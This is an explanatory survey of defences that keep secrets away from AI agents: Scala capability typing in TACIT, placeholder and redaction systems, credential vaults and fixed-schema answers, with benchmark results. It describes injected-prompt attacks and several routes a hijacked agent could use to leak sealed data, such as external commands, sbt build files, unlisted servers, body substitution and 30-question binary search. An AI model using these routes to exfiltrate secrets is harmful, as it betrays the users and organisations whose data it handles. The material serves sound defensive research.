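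The channels stay separate only if the agent has no other way to read the secret data. Coding agents usually have their own tools for reading files and running commands, and an agent that keeps these can open the secret file without going through TACIT. lampepfl therefore recommends switching them off. A newer copy of the documentation, Glama's *TACIT* page, describes the secure channel as a log file that receives the real contents of everything the agent's programs print. The sample configuration puts this log in the /tmp folder, allows the agent to work in /tmp, and doesn't mark the log as secret. Unless TACIT protects the log in some other way, an agent with that configuration could read it. A safer configuration would put the log in a folder that the agent can't reach.

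### Closing the loopholes in Scala

Full Scala has features that let a programmer override the type system. An agent could use them to pass off a function that writes to a file as a pure one. TACIT therefore restricts the agent's programs to a subset of the language called safe mode. The table is based on the six restrictions in Scala's *Safe Mode* documentation.

| Safe mode rules out | What the agent's code could otherwise do |
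|---|---|
| Unchecked type casts and pattern matches | Treat a function that uses a file as if it were pure |
| Features from a module named caps.unsafe | Use variables that capture checking ignores |
| Annotations that switch off checks | Silence the error that would have stopped the program |
| Reflection, which finds and calls methods by name at run time | Call methods that the compiler didn't know the program would use |
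| Code without capture checking, or with untracked changes to variables | Copy a secret from inside map into an ordinary variable outside it |
| Shared library objects that are not themselves safe | Call a library function that has a hidden effect |

The last restriction also removes Scala's ordinary print functions. TACIT supplies its own, which require the input and output capability, so the agent can print from the main program but not from inside `map`.

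A library sometimes needs an unsafe feature for a harmless purpose, such as remembering earlier results to save time. Its author can mark the code as assumed safe, which makes it available to agents without the usual checks. An example in Scala's documentation sends an email only after showing it to the user and getting confirmation. The compiler doesn't verify that such code is safe, so a mistake in it could let every agent bypass the restrictions.

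Safe mode allows exceptions, the errors that interrupt a running program. An exception can carry a message, so an agent could write a function that fails with the secret as its error message. Requiring a capability for every possible exception would be impractical, because even dividing by zero or running out of memory can cause one. Instead, the trusted software runs the agent's function inside a construct called Try, which catches an exception and turns it into an ordinary value that the software can seal like any other result.

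This makes programs harder to debug. In the instructions for one set of tests, Odersky and colleagues warn the agent that an error inside map leaves no trace. The program seems to succeed, and the user gets an empty result. They tell the agent to handle failures by returning a message such as "No matching transaction", which the user can read on the secure channel.

*Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (Pham, Bračevac and colleagues, 2026) points out that Scala had wrongly declared the result of Try to be pure. A failed Try throws its stored exception again when a program asks for its value, so it still holds the capability to throw that exception. The paper's correction lets a type include some kinds of capability and exclude others. The type of a Try now includes the capabilities for throwing exceptions and for similar jumps in a program, but not those for files. The error doesn't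 seem to have opened a route out of a container, because the old type gave pure functions no access to files or the network. But it shows that the declared types of library functions, which the compiler relies on, can be wrong.

### What has to work for the seal to hold

Odersky and colleagues require three properties of the language. Capability safety means that code can't forge a capability or make the compiler lose track of one. For example, an agent must not be able to construct its own CanAccess permission. Capability completeness means that every effect that matters for safety needs a capability, except effects that the running system contains, such as exceptions. A single print function that needed no capability would violate this property. Local purity means that a programmer can restrict a particular function to certain capabilities, or none, without restricting the rest of the program.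 The guarantee for map needs all three, because a function with an empty capture set is harmless only if the set is accurate and no effect is possible without a capability.

The seal also depends on the trusted parts listed earlier, from the compiler to the local model. The library is one of these parts, and its reusable code, including the Classified type and the connection to the trusted model, is about 1,000 lines long. A company that adopts TACIT could review that much code by hand, but reviewing the whole compiler would be a much larger job.

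Mathematical proofs support the rules that the compiler enforces. Xu and colleagues proved that a simplified version of the language is sound, meaning that its types correctly describe what programs do, and they checked the proof by computer. They had redesigned the system after earlier versions turned out to have soundness problems. Xu, Bračevac and colleagues (2026), in *System Capybara*, also proved, again for a simplified language, that a program reads and changes only what its types allow. But a proof about a simplified language doesn't rule out bugs in the real compiler. Odersky and colleagues also acknowledge that a further proof is needed to establish that safe mode delivers capability safety and local purity. Scala's documentation still describes capture checking as "highly experimental and unstable".

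The software has also lagged behind the design. In the paper, the compiler enforces safe mode, but lampepfl's documentation describes a separate validator that searches the agent's code for forbidden patterns, and a plan to move to the compiler's safe mode later. The validator gives a weaker guarantee because it can miss unsafe operations that its author didn't think of. In the newer version of the documentation that Glama hosts, the compiler's safe mode is on by default, in addition to the validator.

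#### External commands and outside servers

The guarantee doesn't cover other programs that the agent starts. TACIT lets an agent run commands from a list of permitted names and returns their output as ordinary text. If the list includes Python, the agent can run a Python program that opens the secret file and prints it. The rule that seals the file applies only to TACIT's own file operations, and the Scala compiler can't check the Python program.

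Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox where security is critical. Even their examples of safe commands, git diff and sbt, can leak secrets. Running git diff prints changed lines, which may include a newly edited password. Scala's standard build tool, sbt, runs code from the project's build files, so an agent that is allowed to edit those files and run sbt can execute any code without safe mode's checks. A sandbox that hides the secret files from external programs would prevent both leaks.

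Network access raises a similar problem in newer versions. According to the documentation on Glama, an agent can now send a sealed value to a permitted server, either as a password with a request or as the body of a message. This lets the agent log in to a service with a key it can't read. The administrator can set a list of permitted servers, but the list is optional. Without it, the agent's program can contact any server it declares. By that description, a hostile agent could declare an attacker's server and send it a sealed document, and the program would compile. The administrator's list is therefore essential if the agent may be hostile.

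The containers protect only confidentiality. An agent can seal any text and write it to a protected file, so it could overwrite the list of keys that controls who may log in to a machine. The newer version has a setting that blocks all writes to protected files. The guarantee also excludes timing leaks, such as a function that runs longer when the secret has a certain value.

### Testing with hostile requests

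Odersky and colleagues ran their leak tests on a software project that had a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents. Some of the 12 ordinary tasks were routine, such as listing the functions described in a public file. Others needed the secrets, such as summarising a confidential incident report or removing the names from employee reviews. The simpler of the ten injected attacks were instructions in code comments or developers' notes. More elaborate ones used a fake error message requesting passwords, a claim that the secrets were only test data, or ready-made Scala code for reading the secret files.

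In five of the 11 malicious requests, the user asked for the secrets directly, and in the other six used a pretext, such as a system administrator's emergency. Pairing every task with every attack gave another 120 trials, for a total of 131. Each model was tested on all of them both with and without containers. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

| Model | Form of the secrets | Secure trials, of 131 | Tasks completed, of 120 |
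|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Sealed | 131 (100%) | 119 (99.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain text | 129 (98.5%) | 100 (83.3%) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Sealed | 131 (100%) | 108 (90.0%) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Plain text | 120 (91.6%) | 106 (88.3%) |

The overall security figures make plain text look safer than it was against a hostile user, because injected attacks make up 120 of the 131 trials and rarely worked. MiniMax M2.5 revealed plain-text secrets in response to most of the malicious requests, but revealed no secrets sealed in containers. The requests were the same in both cases, so the containers almost certainly explain the difference.

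However, eleven requests are too few to show that leaks are rare. A system that leaked on one malicious request in ten would still pass all eleven about 31% of the time. The argument about types is a better reason to expect few leaks, because it applies to every program the compiler accepts, not only those in the test. The benchmark also shows that two models, under these attacks, didn't trigger a flaw in the software. It doesn't test whether a capable attacker could find a bug in the compiler or exploit a careless configuration.

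Both models completed more tasks with sealed secrets than without, but this probably doesn't mean that containers make an agent more capable. The difference was two trials for MiniMax M2.5 and 19 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Odersky and colleagues caution that the larger difference may be an artifact of their setup. Claude Sonnet tends to put more effort into each task, and often exceeded the limit on turns or time. When it noticed an injected instruction, it sometimes stopped to warn the user instead of finishing. The 120 trials also repeat only 12 tasks, so trouble with one task can affect ten results. Still, the agents could write programs that the compiler accepted and get useful work done on data they couldn't see.

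### Changes to the type system in 2026

Capture checking originally recorded which capabilities a function might use, but not what it would do with them. *System Capybara* adds a distinction between reading and writing. It also lets a programmer require that two functions don't interfere. The compiler rejects a program that runs two functions in parallel if both write to the same memory, but accepts it if both only read. A function can also take over a resource, after which the compiler rejects any use of the resource through its old names.

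For sealed data, the most useful effect of this work is better tracking of changes to memory. A function that copies a secret into a variable outside map has leaked it without touching a file or the network. *First-Class Refinement Types for Scala* (2026) describes how the new tracking, together with safe mode, is meant to record every change to memory. The purpose there is to ensure that the conditions programmers attach to types have no side effects, but map relies on the same property.

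Pham and colleagues added the ability to permit or exclude whole categories of capability, as in their correction to Try. An interface could then accept a function that uses any capability except the network, without listing the others. With this and other changes to the library, the share of Scala's standard library that compiles under capture checking rose from 66.7% to 81.7%. The basic rule for sealed data has stayed the same. The container in Zhao and colleagues' later system still has a map operation that accepts only pure functions.

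### Other languages

Odersky and colleagues chose Scala because they consider it the only production-ready language that tracks capabilities in its types, although the tracking is still experimental. They discuss several other foundations, each of which lacks something TACIT needs.

Haskell already separates pure functions from those with side effects, so a container with a safe map operation would be easy to write. But it has no built-in equivalent of a file object that grants access to one file and appears by name in the type of every function that uses it. A programmer would have to represent each such permission with more elaborate types. Older capability languages, such as E and Joe-E, control access by controlling which code holds an object, but they do so only while the program runs, and their types don't show which functions hold which objects. A programmer writing a container in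 E couldn't require a function that holds no capabilities unless the language either added capture sets or stopped functions from holding capabilities altogether.

Developers could also extend another mainstream language or design a new one for agents. Extending a mainstream language would mean adding capability tracking and then restricting the language, as safe mode restricts Scala. A new language could have exactly the right rules, but matching the support that popular languages have would take a large investment, and agents would have few human-written examples to learn from. Scala's capture checking is also rare in training data, but the agents in these tests managed with a description of the available operations and a few examples. This suggests a new language might be less of an obstacle for the models than for the people who build its tools and review its programs.

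## Deciding what to seal, and placeholders inside text

TACIT seals a file only if an administrator has marked it as secret. If someone pastes a password into an ordinary file, the agent reads it in plain text and the compiler raises no error. Handles have the same limit, because the software that issues them must first identify which values to hide. The problem is hardest when a secret appears inside text that the agent needs to read, such as an email or an error log. Sealing the whole text would often make the task impossible, so placeholder systems replace only the sensitive strings. They hide secrets from the agent and from the company that hosts its model, but they do little against hostile instructions in the surrounding text, which the agent still reads.

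### Four ways to recognise sensitive data

An administrator can label whole sources, as TACIT does with folders. The software then doesn't have to examine the contents, so this works even for secrets with no recognisable form. Labelling fails when a secret turns up somewhere unexpected. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) gives an example from the logs of a real agent. While debugging an experiment, the agent listed the programs running on the computer, and one program's command line contained the access key for a cloud service. The key entered the context in an ordinary tool result, where a rule about secret folders would not have caught it.

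If the data comes as records, software can decide field by field what to seal. Ma and Schmid tested a detector that reads the names and types of fields and the task's privacy instructions, but never the values. On the AgentLeak scenarios they used to develop it, it found 44,448 of 44,799 protected fields, or 99.2%. About 13% of the fields it marked were not sensitive. The 351 fields it missed were in 117 of the 996 scenarios, or nearly 12%. A field detector also can't distinguish a delivery instruction from a bank account number in a free-text "notes" field.

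Pattern matching searches the text itself. VibeGuard, an open-source redaction tool, has a rule for US social security numbers that looks for three, two and four digits separated by hyphens. It finds these numbers anywhere in the text, but it would also match a part number in the same format and miss a social security number without hyphens. Patterns don't help with sensitive data that has no fixed format, such as the filename layoff_bob.pdf. On 30 test filenames, SlotGuard's rules raised no false alarms but found only 40% of the sensitive ones.

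A model can use the meaning of the text. When Xia and Park added a small local model to their rules, it found all the sensitive filenames, although about one in six of the names it flagged was harmless. But each check took about 0.74 seconds, whereas the rules processed a whole agent turn in 14 millionths of a second. Xia and Park therefore made the model optional.

*BodhiPromptShield* (Ma, Wu and Yan, 2026), a separate project from SecureClaw, compared several detectors on 300 AI4Privacy documents with marked personal details and 493 PrivacyLens records of agents doing tasks that involve private information. The table gives the percentage of exact identifiers that remained readable and the percentage of non-sensitive text that survived.

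| Detector | Identifiers left, AI4Privacy | Identifiers left, PrivacyLens | Other text kept, respectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 67.4 | 11.8 | 98 and 99 |
| spaCy, which recognises names, organisations and places | 74.5 | 65.3 | 96 and 92 |
| Microsoft Presidio, which combines patterns and name recognition | 52.2 | 8.9 | 97 and 93 |
| A small language model told to rewrite the text | 22.1 | 60.3 | 94 and 93 |
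| A small detector trained to find sensitive strings | 7.4 | 1.8 | 80 and 75 |

Patterns did far better on PrivacyLens than on AI4Privacy because most of the identifiers in PrivacyLens are email addresses and names in regular forms. The rewriting model did well on AI4Privacy and badly on PrivacyLens. A company therefore can't rely on a detector's score on somebody else's documents. Of the five methods in the table, the trained detector missed the fewest identifiers on both collections, but it also removed a fifth to a quarter of the harmless text. Another method that combines patterns with name recognition did slightly better on PrivacyLens, leaving 1.4% of identifiers readable, but it left 46.7% readable on AI4Privacy.

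All these figures are for text that nobody had altered to avoid detection. When Ma and colleagues spelled digits out as words, the trained detector missed 28.2% of the strings it had previously caught. When they swapped upper and lower case, it missed 18.4%. Inserting invisible characters got past a simpler, rule-based detector 99.7% of the time. None of the detectors cleaned up the text before searching it, which would be an easy defence against invisible characters but not against spelled-out numbers.

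### What happens when the detector misses a field

SecureClaw's guarantee assumes that the gateway correctly identifies every protected field. Ma and Schmid tested the effect of errors by making the gateway miss fields at random. They ran all 996 AgentLeak scenarios at each setting and counted a leak if a protected value appeared in the final answer, a message between agents or shared memory.

| Protected fields missed | Attacked scenarios with a leak, of 496 |
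|---|---|
| 1% | 18 (3.6%) |
| 5% | 44 (8.9%) |
| 10% | 65 (13.1%) |
| 20% | 85 (17.1%) |

The leak rate is higher than the miss rate in the first three rows because each scenario has many fields, and one leaked value is enough to count. The table also understates exposure to the company that hosts the model. In a scenario with 29 sensitive fields, the median in AgentLeak, a 5% miss rate leaves at least one field unsealed about 77% of the time. Agents repeated a missed value in far fewer scenarios, but the host can receive a value that the agent never repeats.

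Marking too many fields as sensitive did less harm. Ma and Schmid had the gateway seal all the sensitive fields and up to 20% of the non-sensitive ones. Nothing leaked, and task completion stayed between 81.6% and 82.2%. Another run used a deliberately cautious detector that relied only on the schema, the description of the record's fields. Again nothing leaked, and 85.9% of the tasks were completed.

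This is a good reason to seal a field when in doubt, at least for tasks like these. AgentLeak's tasks typically need only three of the sensitive fields, so sealing an extra one rarely hides something the agent has to read. Sealing too much is likely to cause more problems when an agent edits code or follows an error message, because a harmless-looking string may be essential.

### Replacing a string and putting it back

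Anthropic's November 2025 post *Code execution with MCP* describes an agent copying customers' contact details from a spreadsheet into Salesforce, a sales database. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. The MCP client, the software between the model and the tools, replaces names, phone numbers and email addresses with placeholders before the model sees them. In Obot AI's *Building with MCP*, which reproduces the example, the model sees placeholders such as EMAIL_1 and PHONE_1. When the agent calls the Salesforce tool, the client looks up the real values and sends those.

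Anthropic doesn't explain how the client would recognise personal data, and Willison (2025) noted that the post came without code to run. Anthropic also claims more broadly that results stay in the environment where the agent's code runs unless the code logs or returns them. That prevents accidental exposure, but the agent writes the code, so a hijacked agent could print the spreadsheet. The automatic replacement is therefore the stronger protection.

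A system that handles several steps must also deal with what the tools send back. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection*, built one for agents that reuse examples from earlier work. Suppose that an example contains a hospital patient's identifier:

1. A trusted model on the local machine finds the identifier.
2. Local software replaces it with a placeholder, h7, and stores the real value, its type and its position in a private table.
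3. The remote model reads the example with the placeholder in it, and writes the call lookup(patient=h7).
4. Just before the call runs, the local software resolves h7 to the real identifier.
5. The software replaces protected values in the result before the remote model sees it.

Li and colleagues tested this on two kinds of task. In the first, the agent retrieved four earlier examples and wrote a program to query a database of de-identified hospital records. In the second, it used three examples from a collection of 500 shopping records to build a product search. The remote models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.5. Without protection, private values reached the remote model in 78.5% of the hospital trials and all of the shopping trials.

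Ordinary masking, which replaces values and never restores them, nearly eliminated leaks in the hospital trials. But only 59% of the attempts with DeepSeek and 45% with MiniMax ran successfully, since the database can't look up a patient called h7. Masking also failed to keep the shopping data private. The search tool's results brought protected values back into the context in 6% of trials with DeepSeek and 23% with MiniMax. The full loop avoided most of these failures, although the amount of text it replaced made a large difference:

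| Hospital tasks | Correct answers, DeepSeek | Correct answers, MiniMax | Highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace whole fields | 52.3% | 6.2% | 0.3% |
| Replace only the sensitive strings | 84.2% | 76.8% | 1.0% |

A field in an earlier example may contain an entire query. If the software replaces the whole field with a placeholder, the remote model can't see the operators and argument structure it was supposed to imitate. In one set of runs with DeepSeek, replacing whole fields led to 78 failures in formatting or running the program, compared with 15 when the software replaced only the sensitive strings. When Li and colleagues kept the placeholders for sensitive strings but switched off the step that restores the values, correct answers fell from 84.2% to 4.8%.

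On the shopping tasks, replacing individual strings leaked data in 7% of trials with DeepSeek and 12% with MiniMax, compared with under 1% for replacing whole fields, because a local model had to find each string. That model relied on instructions prepared for each kind of data. Without them, it missed so much that the leak rate with DeepSeek was 89%. The tests counted only exact or slightly altered copies of listed values, so counting paraphrases could raise all these rates.

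### Keeping file paths and commands usable

A coding agent reads file paths, server names and commands, and uses their structure to decide what to do. Xia and Park designed SlotGuard to preserve that structure. It runs on the user's machine, between the agent's software and the model provider, and assumes that the provider answers honestly but may keep whatever it receives. For a path, it hides the parts that identify people or projects and leaves the rest:

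```text
/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf
[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf
```

The model can still identify the file as a PDF in a folder of legal documents. For a password or key, SlotGuard substitutes a fake one in the same format, so the command around it still looks complete. Before a tool runs, SlotGuard checks that each placeholder exists in the current session, has the expected type and refers to something within the permitted folders, and then restores the real value.

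Xia and Park gave four models 200 synthetic tasks. They compared SlotGuard with generic redaction, which replaces a value with a bare label such as PATH, and with VibeGuard-style placeholders, which combine a category with a code. The table gives the percentage of tasks that succeeded.

| What the model sees | Llama-3.3-70B | Kimi-K2.6 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 93.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
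| Generic redaction | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| VibeGuard-style placeholders | 31.5 | 21.5 | 20.5 | 38.5 |
| SlotGuard placeholders | 93.5 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 89.5 |

The VibeGuard-style placeholders could be restored too, so the gap between the last two rows comes mostly from the information each placeholder left visible. The pattern was the same when the models had to pick the right file in 160 exercises based on TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work. SlotGuard scored between 87.5% and 95%, and VibeGuard-style placeholders between 27% and 37%. Those exercises used only 40 distinct file references, each placed in four folders. The models only had to choose a file by its partly hidden path, which is a much smaller task than completing the original office work.

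To measure leaks, Xia and Park generated 30 sessions containing 9,229 paths and another 200 sessions containing 852 planted credentials. SlotGuard removed every character they had marked as sensitive in the paths, and no credential leaked. Simple typed placeholders leaked the 200 credentials (23.5%) that had been split into pieces, because a search for the complete string doesn't find them. SlotGuard keeps a record of protected values and uses keywords and patterns to link later fragments and variants to them.

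Perfect scores on planted secrets mostly show that the software handles the cases its designers thought of. SlotGuard missed one of 24 deliberately awkward inputs, the path /root/.ssh/id_rsa. This isn't an obscure case, because the path is a standard location for a private login key, though the path alone doesn't give anyone the key. Xia and Park didn't test an attacker who tries to work out the hidden values from the remaining text.

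### What a placeholder reveals

Placeholders differ in how much they tell the model, and anything the model can learn from one is also available to its host.

| Kind | Example | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Random token | X7Q2 | Which mentions refer to the same value, if the software reuses the token |
| Typed token | PERSON_1, API_KEY_2 | The category, and how many different values of that category appear |
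| Format-preserving fake | A false key of the same length | The format, and often the service that issued the key |
| Description | "an address in a major city" | Whatever the description keeps |

The software usually has to reuse a placeholder, because the model needs to know that two emails mention the same person. SlotGuard therefore computes a path's or name's internal identifier as

u(v) = HMAC(k, type ‖ v)

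where v is the value and k is a key that changes with each session. The same value always produces the same identifier within a session. SecureClaw's reference IDs hide this kind of repetition, but an agent can't use them to match records.

SlotGuard creates a fake credential by keeping parts of the real one's format, such as its length, prefix and permitted characters, and choosing at random among the strings that fit. The fake reveals nothing about the rest of the key, but the details it keeps can be informative. For example, the prefix xoxp- identifies a Slack token. Unlike a typed token, a fake has no label saying "API key", although a reader could often guess that it is one from the surrounding command.

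Realistic fakes can mislead an agent that has to reason about them. Ma and colleagues ran 200 PrivacyLens tasks with a 32-billion-parameter open model, and the benchmark's own judge model scored each result for helpfulness from 0 to 3. Unprotected text scored 2.42, and typed tokens with the trained detector scored 2.21. A method that replaced names and other details with plausible false ones scored 1.69, because the agent acted on the false details. SlotGuard uses fakes only for credentials, which an agent copies without drawing conclusions from them.

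Descriptions kept the text useful, with a score of 2.27, but hardly protected it. Exact identifiers appeared in the agent's final action 12.9% of the time, compared to 13.7% without protection and 3.1% with typed tokens.

#### Returning digits the model can't read

Random fakes don't work if the agent needs part of the hidden value. A shopping site may ask for the last four digits of a card, and the last four digits of a fake are useless. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Security of AI Agents*, proposed an encryption method that allows the model to cut out a piece of the encrypted text:

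E(m[i…j]) = E(m)[i…j]

Here m is the secret, E encrypts it, and [i…j] selects characters i through j. Encrypting a piece of the secret gives the same result as taking that piece from the encrypted secret, so trusted software can decrypt any piece the model returns.

They tested this with social security numbers. The agent fetched an encrypted number and had to return part of it, such as the first three or last four digits. Software outside the model then decrypted its answer. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo were unreliable at selecting digits, but encryption made almost no difference: each succeeded in 38% of 100 tasks with encrypted numbers and 40% with plain ones.

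The method has a serious weakness if the equation holds for every piece. A single digit is also a piece, so each digit must always have the same replacement. That is a simple substitution cipher, which reveals repeated digits and is easy to break with a few known examples. He and colleagues suggest dividing the number into chunks before encrypting it, but a four-digit chunk still has only 10,000 possible values. Today, an agent could instead ask trusted software for the last four digits of a sealed value. The experiment is still useful early evidence that a model can work with the form of a secret without knowing its contents.

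### When to restore the value

Restoring a value too early can undo the protection. Ma and colleagues compared two versions of the same system on the 200 PrivacyLens tasks. One restored values while the agent was still planning, and the other waited until an authorised action was about to run. Early restoration left 51.0% of protected values readable in the text released to the agent, compared with 1.6% for late restoration.

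This difference follows almost directly from the design, so the agent's behaviour is a better test. Before any final restoration, the agent's actions contained 4.8% of the identifiers in the early version and 2.7% in the late version. Late restoration didn't make the agent noticeably less helpful. The late version scored 2.26 for helpfulness and the early version 2.15, a difference small enough to be chance. Ma and colleagues call this difference a cost of waiting, but the late version has the higher score.

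Removing identifiers also leaves many facts in place. In a smaller check, a human reader judged whether each of 102 pieces of protected or unprotected text still revealed a particular sensitive fact. All the unprotected pieces did, as did between 24% and 53% of the pieces protected by each of five methods. These percentages are rough because there were only 17 pieces per method. An AI judge answering the same questions agreed with the human little more often than chance would predict, so leak rates based only on a model's judgement may be unreliable.

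Placeholders did not reliably stop prompt injection either. In 74 AgentDojo trials designed to send user data to an attacker, 74.3% of attacks succeeded without protection and 63.5% with the stricter version of the placeholder system. The sample is too small to rule out chance as the cause of this difference. But the attacker usually got a placeholder instead of the real value, so successful attacks did less damage.

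### Credentials as the simplest case

Most of these difficulties don't arise with passwords and access keys. The owner already knows which strings are secret, so nobody has to detect them, and the agent almost never needs to read them. Several agent products now keep the key outside the agent's environment and insert it into requests as they leave that environment.

Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* documents this for agents that run on the company's servers. The developer stores a key in a vault under a name, such as NOTION_API_KEY. In the sandbox where the agent's commands run, the variable with that name contains only a placeholder. When a command sends a request to Notion, software at the edge of the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real key. This is stricter than OpenHands, where the command itself receives the real secret. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* lists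 Notion among the companies using the feature; Notion uses it to let agents upload files.

The developer can restrict where the key goes. One setting lists the permitted servers. Without it, a hijacked agent could send the placeholder to an attacker's server, and the software would insert the real key. Another setting limits the replacement to request headers, where most services expect a key. If the software also replaces placeholders in the request body, an agent could write the placeholder into a shared document and publish the key. Anthropic recommends limiting the servers and describes the headers-only setting as narrower, but by default the software replaces placeholders in both the headers and the body.

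Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a similar system for agents on a user's own computer. A proxy, a program that relays network traffic, runs outside the sandbox and adds the key to encrypted requests. For custom secrets, it replaces placeholders only in headers. OpenClaw's *Secrets* covers the earlier step of getting the key from the user. The agent asks for a credential by name, the user types the value into a trusted prompt, and it goes into storage without entering the chat. OpenClaw's *Secret store and egress* adds a proxy that passes placeholders to commands instead of keys, but this proxy is off by default.

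Some programs do need to process the key locally. A program that checks the key's format at startup may reject the placeholder, so Docker lets the user choose a custom one, such as a format-preserving fake. Programs that use the key to compute a signature are harder to support, because a signature made from a placeholder is invalid. Amazon's cloud services use such signatures, and Anthropic's documentation lists them as incompatible with the feature.

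Servers can also send secrets back. Some services accept a long-term key and return a temporary token, and with Anthropic's vaults that token arrives in the sandbox in plain text. Anthropic advises developers to exchange the key themselves and store the token in the vault. Docker can keep tokens from supported sign-in systems outside the sandbox. It also searches responses for any custom secret it has just inserted and masks any copies it finds, including those in common encodings such as base64. Docker warns that this can miss a secret that the server has split across several fields, the same weakness that Xia and Park found in simple placeholders.

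## Letting the agent learn something about the contents

An agent can use a password without knowing anything about it, but it often needs a fact from an email or an invoice to choose its next step. For example, a user might ask the agent to read the latest three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. If the emails stay sealed, the agent can't tell whether to create the event. Costa and colleagues sorted the AgentDojo tasks by hand and found that the right tool calls depend on the data in 5% of the workspace tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but in over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks.

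For these tasks, trusted software has to release something about the contents. The table lists the options from least to most revealing, using the earlier invoice as the example. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely.

| What the agent learns | Example | The most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The reference INV_42 | 0 bits |
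| The type or schema | The record has a vendor, an amount, a due date and notes | Nothing about the values |
| A yes/no answer | Is the amount under $5,000? | 1 bit |
| A choice from a list | Is this a new bill, a reminder or a credit note? | 1.58 bits for three options |
| A short summary | Vendor A, $4.2k, due Friday | About 3,400 bits for 512 characters of plain text |
| The full text | The whole invoice | Everything |

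Even a schema can be revealing, since a medical record with a field for HIV test results suggests that the patient took the test. The agent needs a release only when the contents affect what it should do, so some tasks that involve reading need none. For example, an agent in FIDES can summarise three emails and post the summary on Slack by having a quarantined model (a second model without tools) write the summary into a new variable, which the agent sends without reading. TACIT's trusted model also returns its results sealed.

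### Answers in a fixed form

FIDES has a tool called query_llm, which passes a question and the contents of a variable to the quarantined model. The agent also specifies an output schema, such as "true or false" or a list of permitted answers. Constrained decoding then stops the model from producing anything else. For the meeting request, the agent works as follows:

1. It fetches the emails, and FIDES stores them as #read_emails_0.
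2. It asks the quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request, with a Boolean (true or false) as the output type. FIDES stores the answer as #query_llm_0.
3. It opens #query_llm_0 and reads "true".
4. It asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants in the format that the calendar tool expects. FIDES stores these as #query_llm_1.
5. It calls the calendar tool with #query_llm_1, without reading the details.

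The agent has learned one bit about the emails. With a list of answers such as "schedule a meeting", "send an out-of-office reply" and "forward the email", it could choose between several actions in the same way.

The answer still comes from untrusted emails, so under the rules described earlier, opening it would make the agent's context untrusted and block the calendar call. FIDES avoids this by adding the answer's type to its label. It orders types by how much information they can carry:

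bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

Here enum means a choice from the listed values, string means any text, and ⊑ means "carries no more than". A policy can then let the agent create a calendar event after reading an untrusted Boolean, but not after reading an untrusted string. A similar rule can protect secrets, for example by letting out a yes/no answer about a confidential file but not the file's text.

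A hostile email can still make the quarantined model give the wrong answer. For example, the attacker could make the model answer "true" when the correct answer is "false", and so put a fake meeting in the user's calendar. But a true-or-false answer can't contain an instruction to forward the mailbox, so the attacker can influence only a choice that the agent was already going to make.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built agents around this idea in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. Their quarantined model may return only integers, decimal numbers, Booleans and choices from a list that the developer has checked. In a shopping agent, it turns each customer review into two integers, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. In an agent that fixes software bugs, it returns details such as the file, the line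 number and the type of bug. They also cap the length of lists, because a long enough list of integers could spell out a sentence, one number per letter.

No injections succeeded in the three case studies, which also included a calendar agent. But Jacob and colleagues exclude attacks that only feed the agent false information. A seller who posts fifty fake positive reviews could still get the agent to buy a bad product, because the integers would accurately reflect what those reviews say.

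A fixed schema also needs a value for cases where the contents don't answer the question. *SPA* (2026), a later system with a similar quarantined model, instructs that model to return an explicit failure value if the schema provides one. Without such a value, a model that must answer true or false has to guess in those cases.

Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their experiments because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it, so the AgentDojo results for FIDES described earlier are not evidence about fixed schemas. Support for fixed schemas comes from the argument about types and from smaller tests, such as those by Jacob and colleagues.

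That argument is also much stronger for prompt injection than for secrecy. A nine-digit number can't contain instructions, so an agent can safely accept one as an answer from a hostile email. But if the number is someone's social security number, the answer reveals the entire secret. Even a one-bit answer can do this, such as whether a patient has a particular disease.

### How small answers add up

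An answer with n equally likely values carries log₂ n bits, and less if some values are more likely than others. The maximum for each kind of answer is therefore:

- Yes or no: log₂ 2 = 1 bit
- A choice of three: log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits
- A nine-digit number: log₂ 1,000,000,000 ≈ 29.9 bits

A rule that allows only yes/no answers limits what an agent can learn from each question, but not what it can learn in total. To find a nine-digit number, the agent could ask whether it is at least 500,000,000, then whether it is in the upper half of the remaining range, and so on. Each answer halves the number of possibilities, so 30 questions are enough to identify the number. A four-digit PIN takes at most 14.

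The type labels in FIDES can't capture this. The join of bool and bool is bool, so the type part of the label is the same after thirty yes/no answers as after one. This may be acceptable in FIDES, which trusts the model that asks the questions, but a hijacked or malicious agent could exploit it deliberately.

*Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026) measured a similar effect with disguised numbers. Sixty synthetic firms each asked a remote model 16 questions about the same private figures. When the software disguised the figures differently for every question, an attacker who linked the questions recovered more of the figures as the number of questions grew, because each new disguise gave another clue to the same numbers. When the software reused one disguise, recovery stayed near the level for a single question.

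A running budget would limit the total, but FIDES and SecureClaw don't have one. *MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does, called Minimum-Necessary Communication (MNC), for agents that send messages to each other. For example, one agent may know why its user is busy, but the agent arranging a meeting needs only a free time slot. The application prepares several possible messages, from the full explanation down to the slot alone. MNC discards any that don't contain enough for the task and, of the rest, sends the one with the lowest estimated risk.

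A version called MNC-L also keeps a ledger. It estimates how much each new message would add to what an observer could infer from all the earlier ones, and subtracts that amount from a fixed budget. If every useful message would exceed the budget, MNC-L gives the work to a trusted service, asks the user or refuses.

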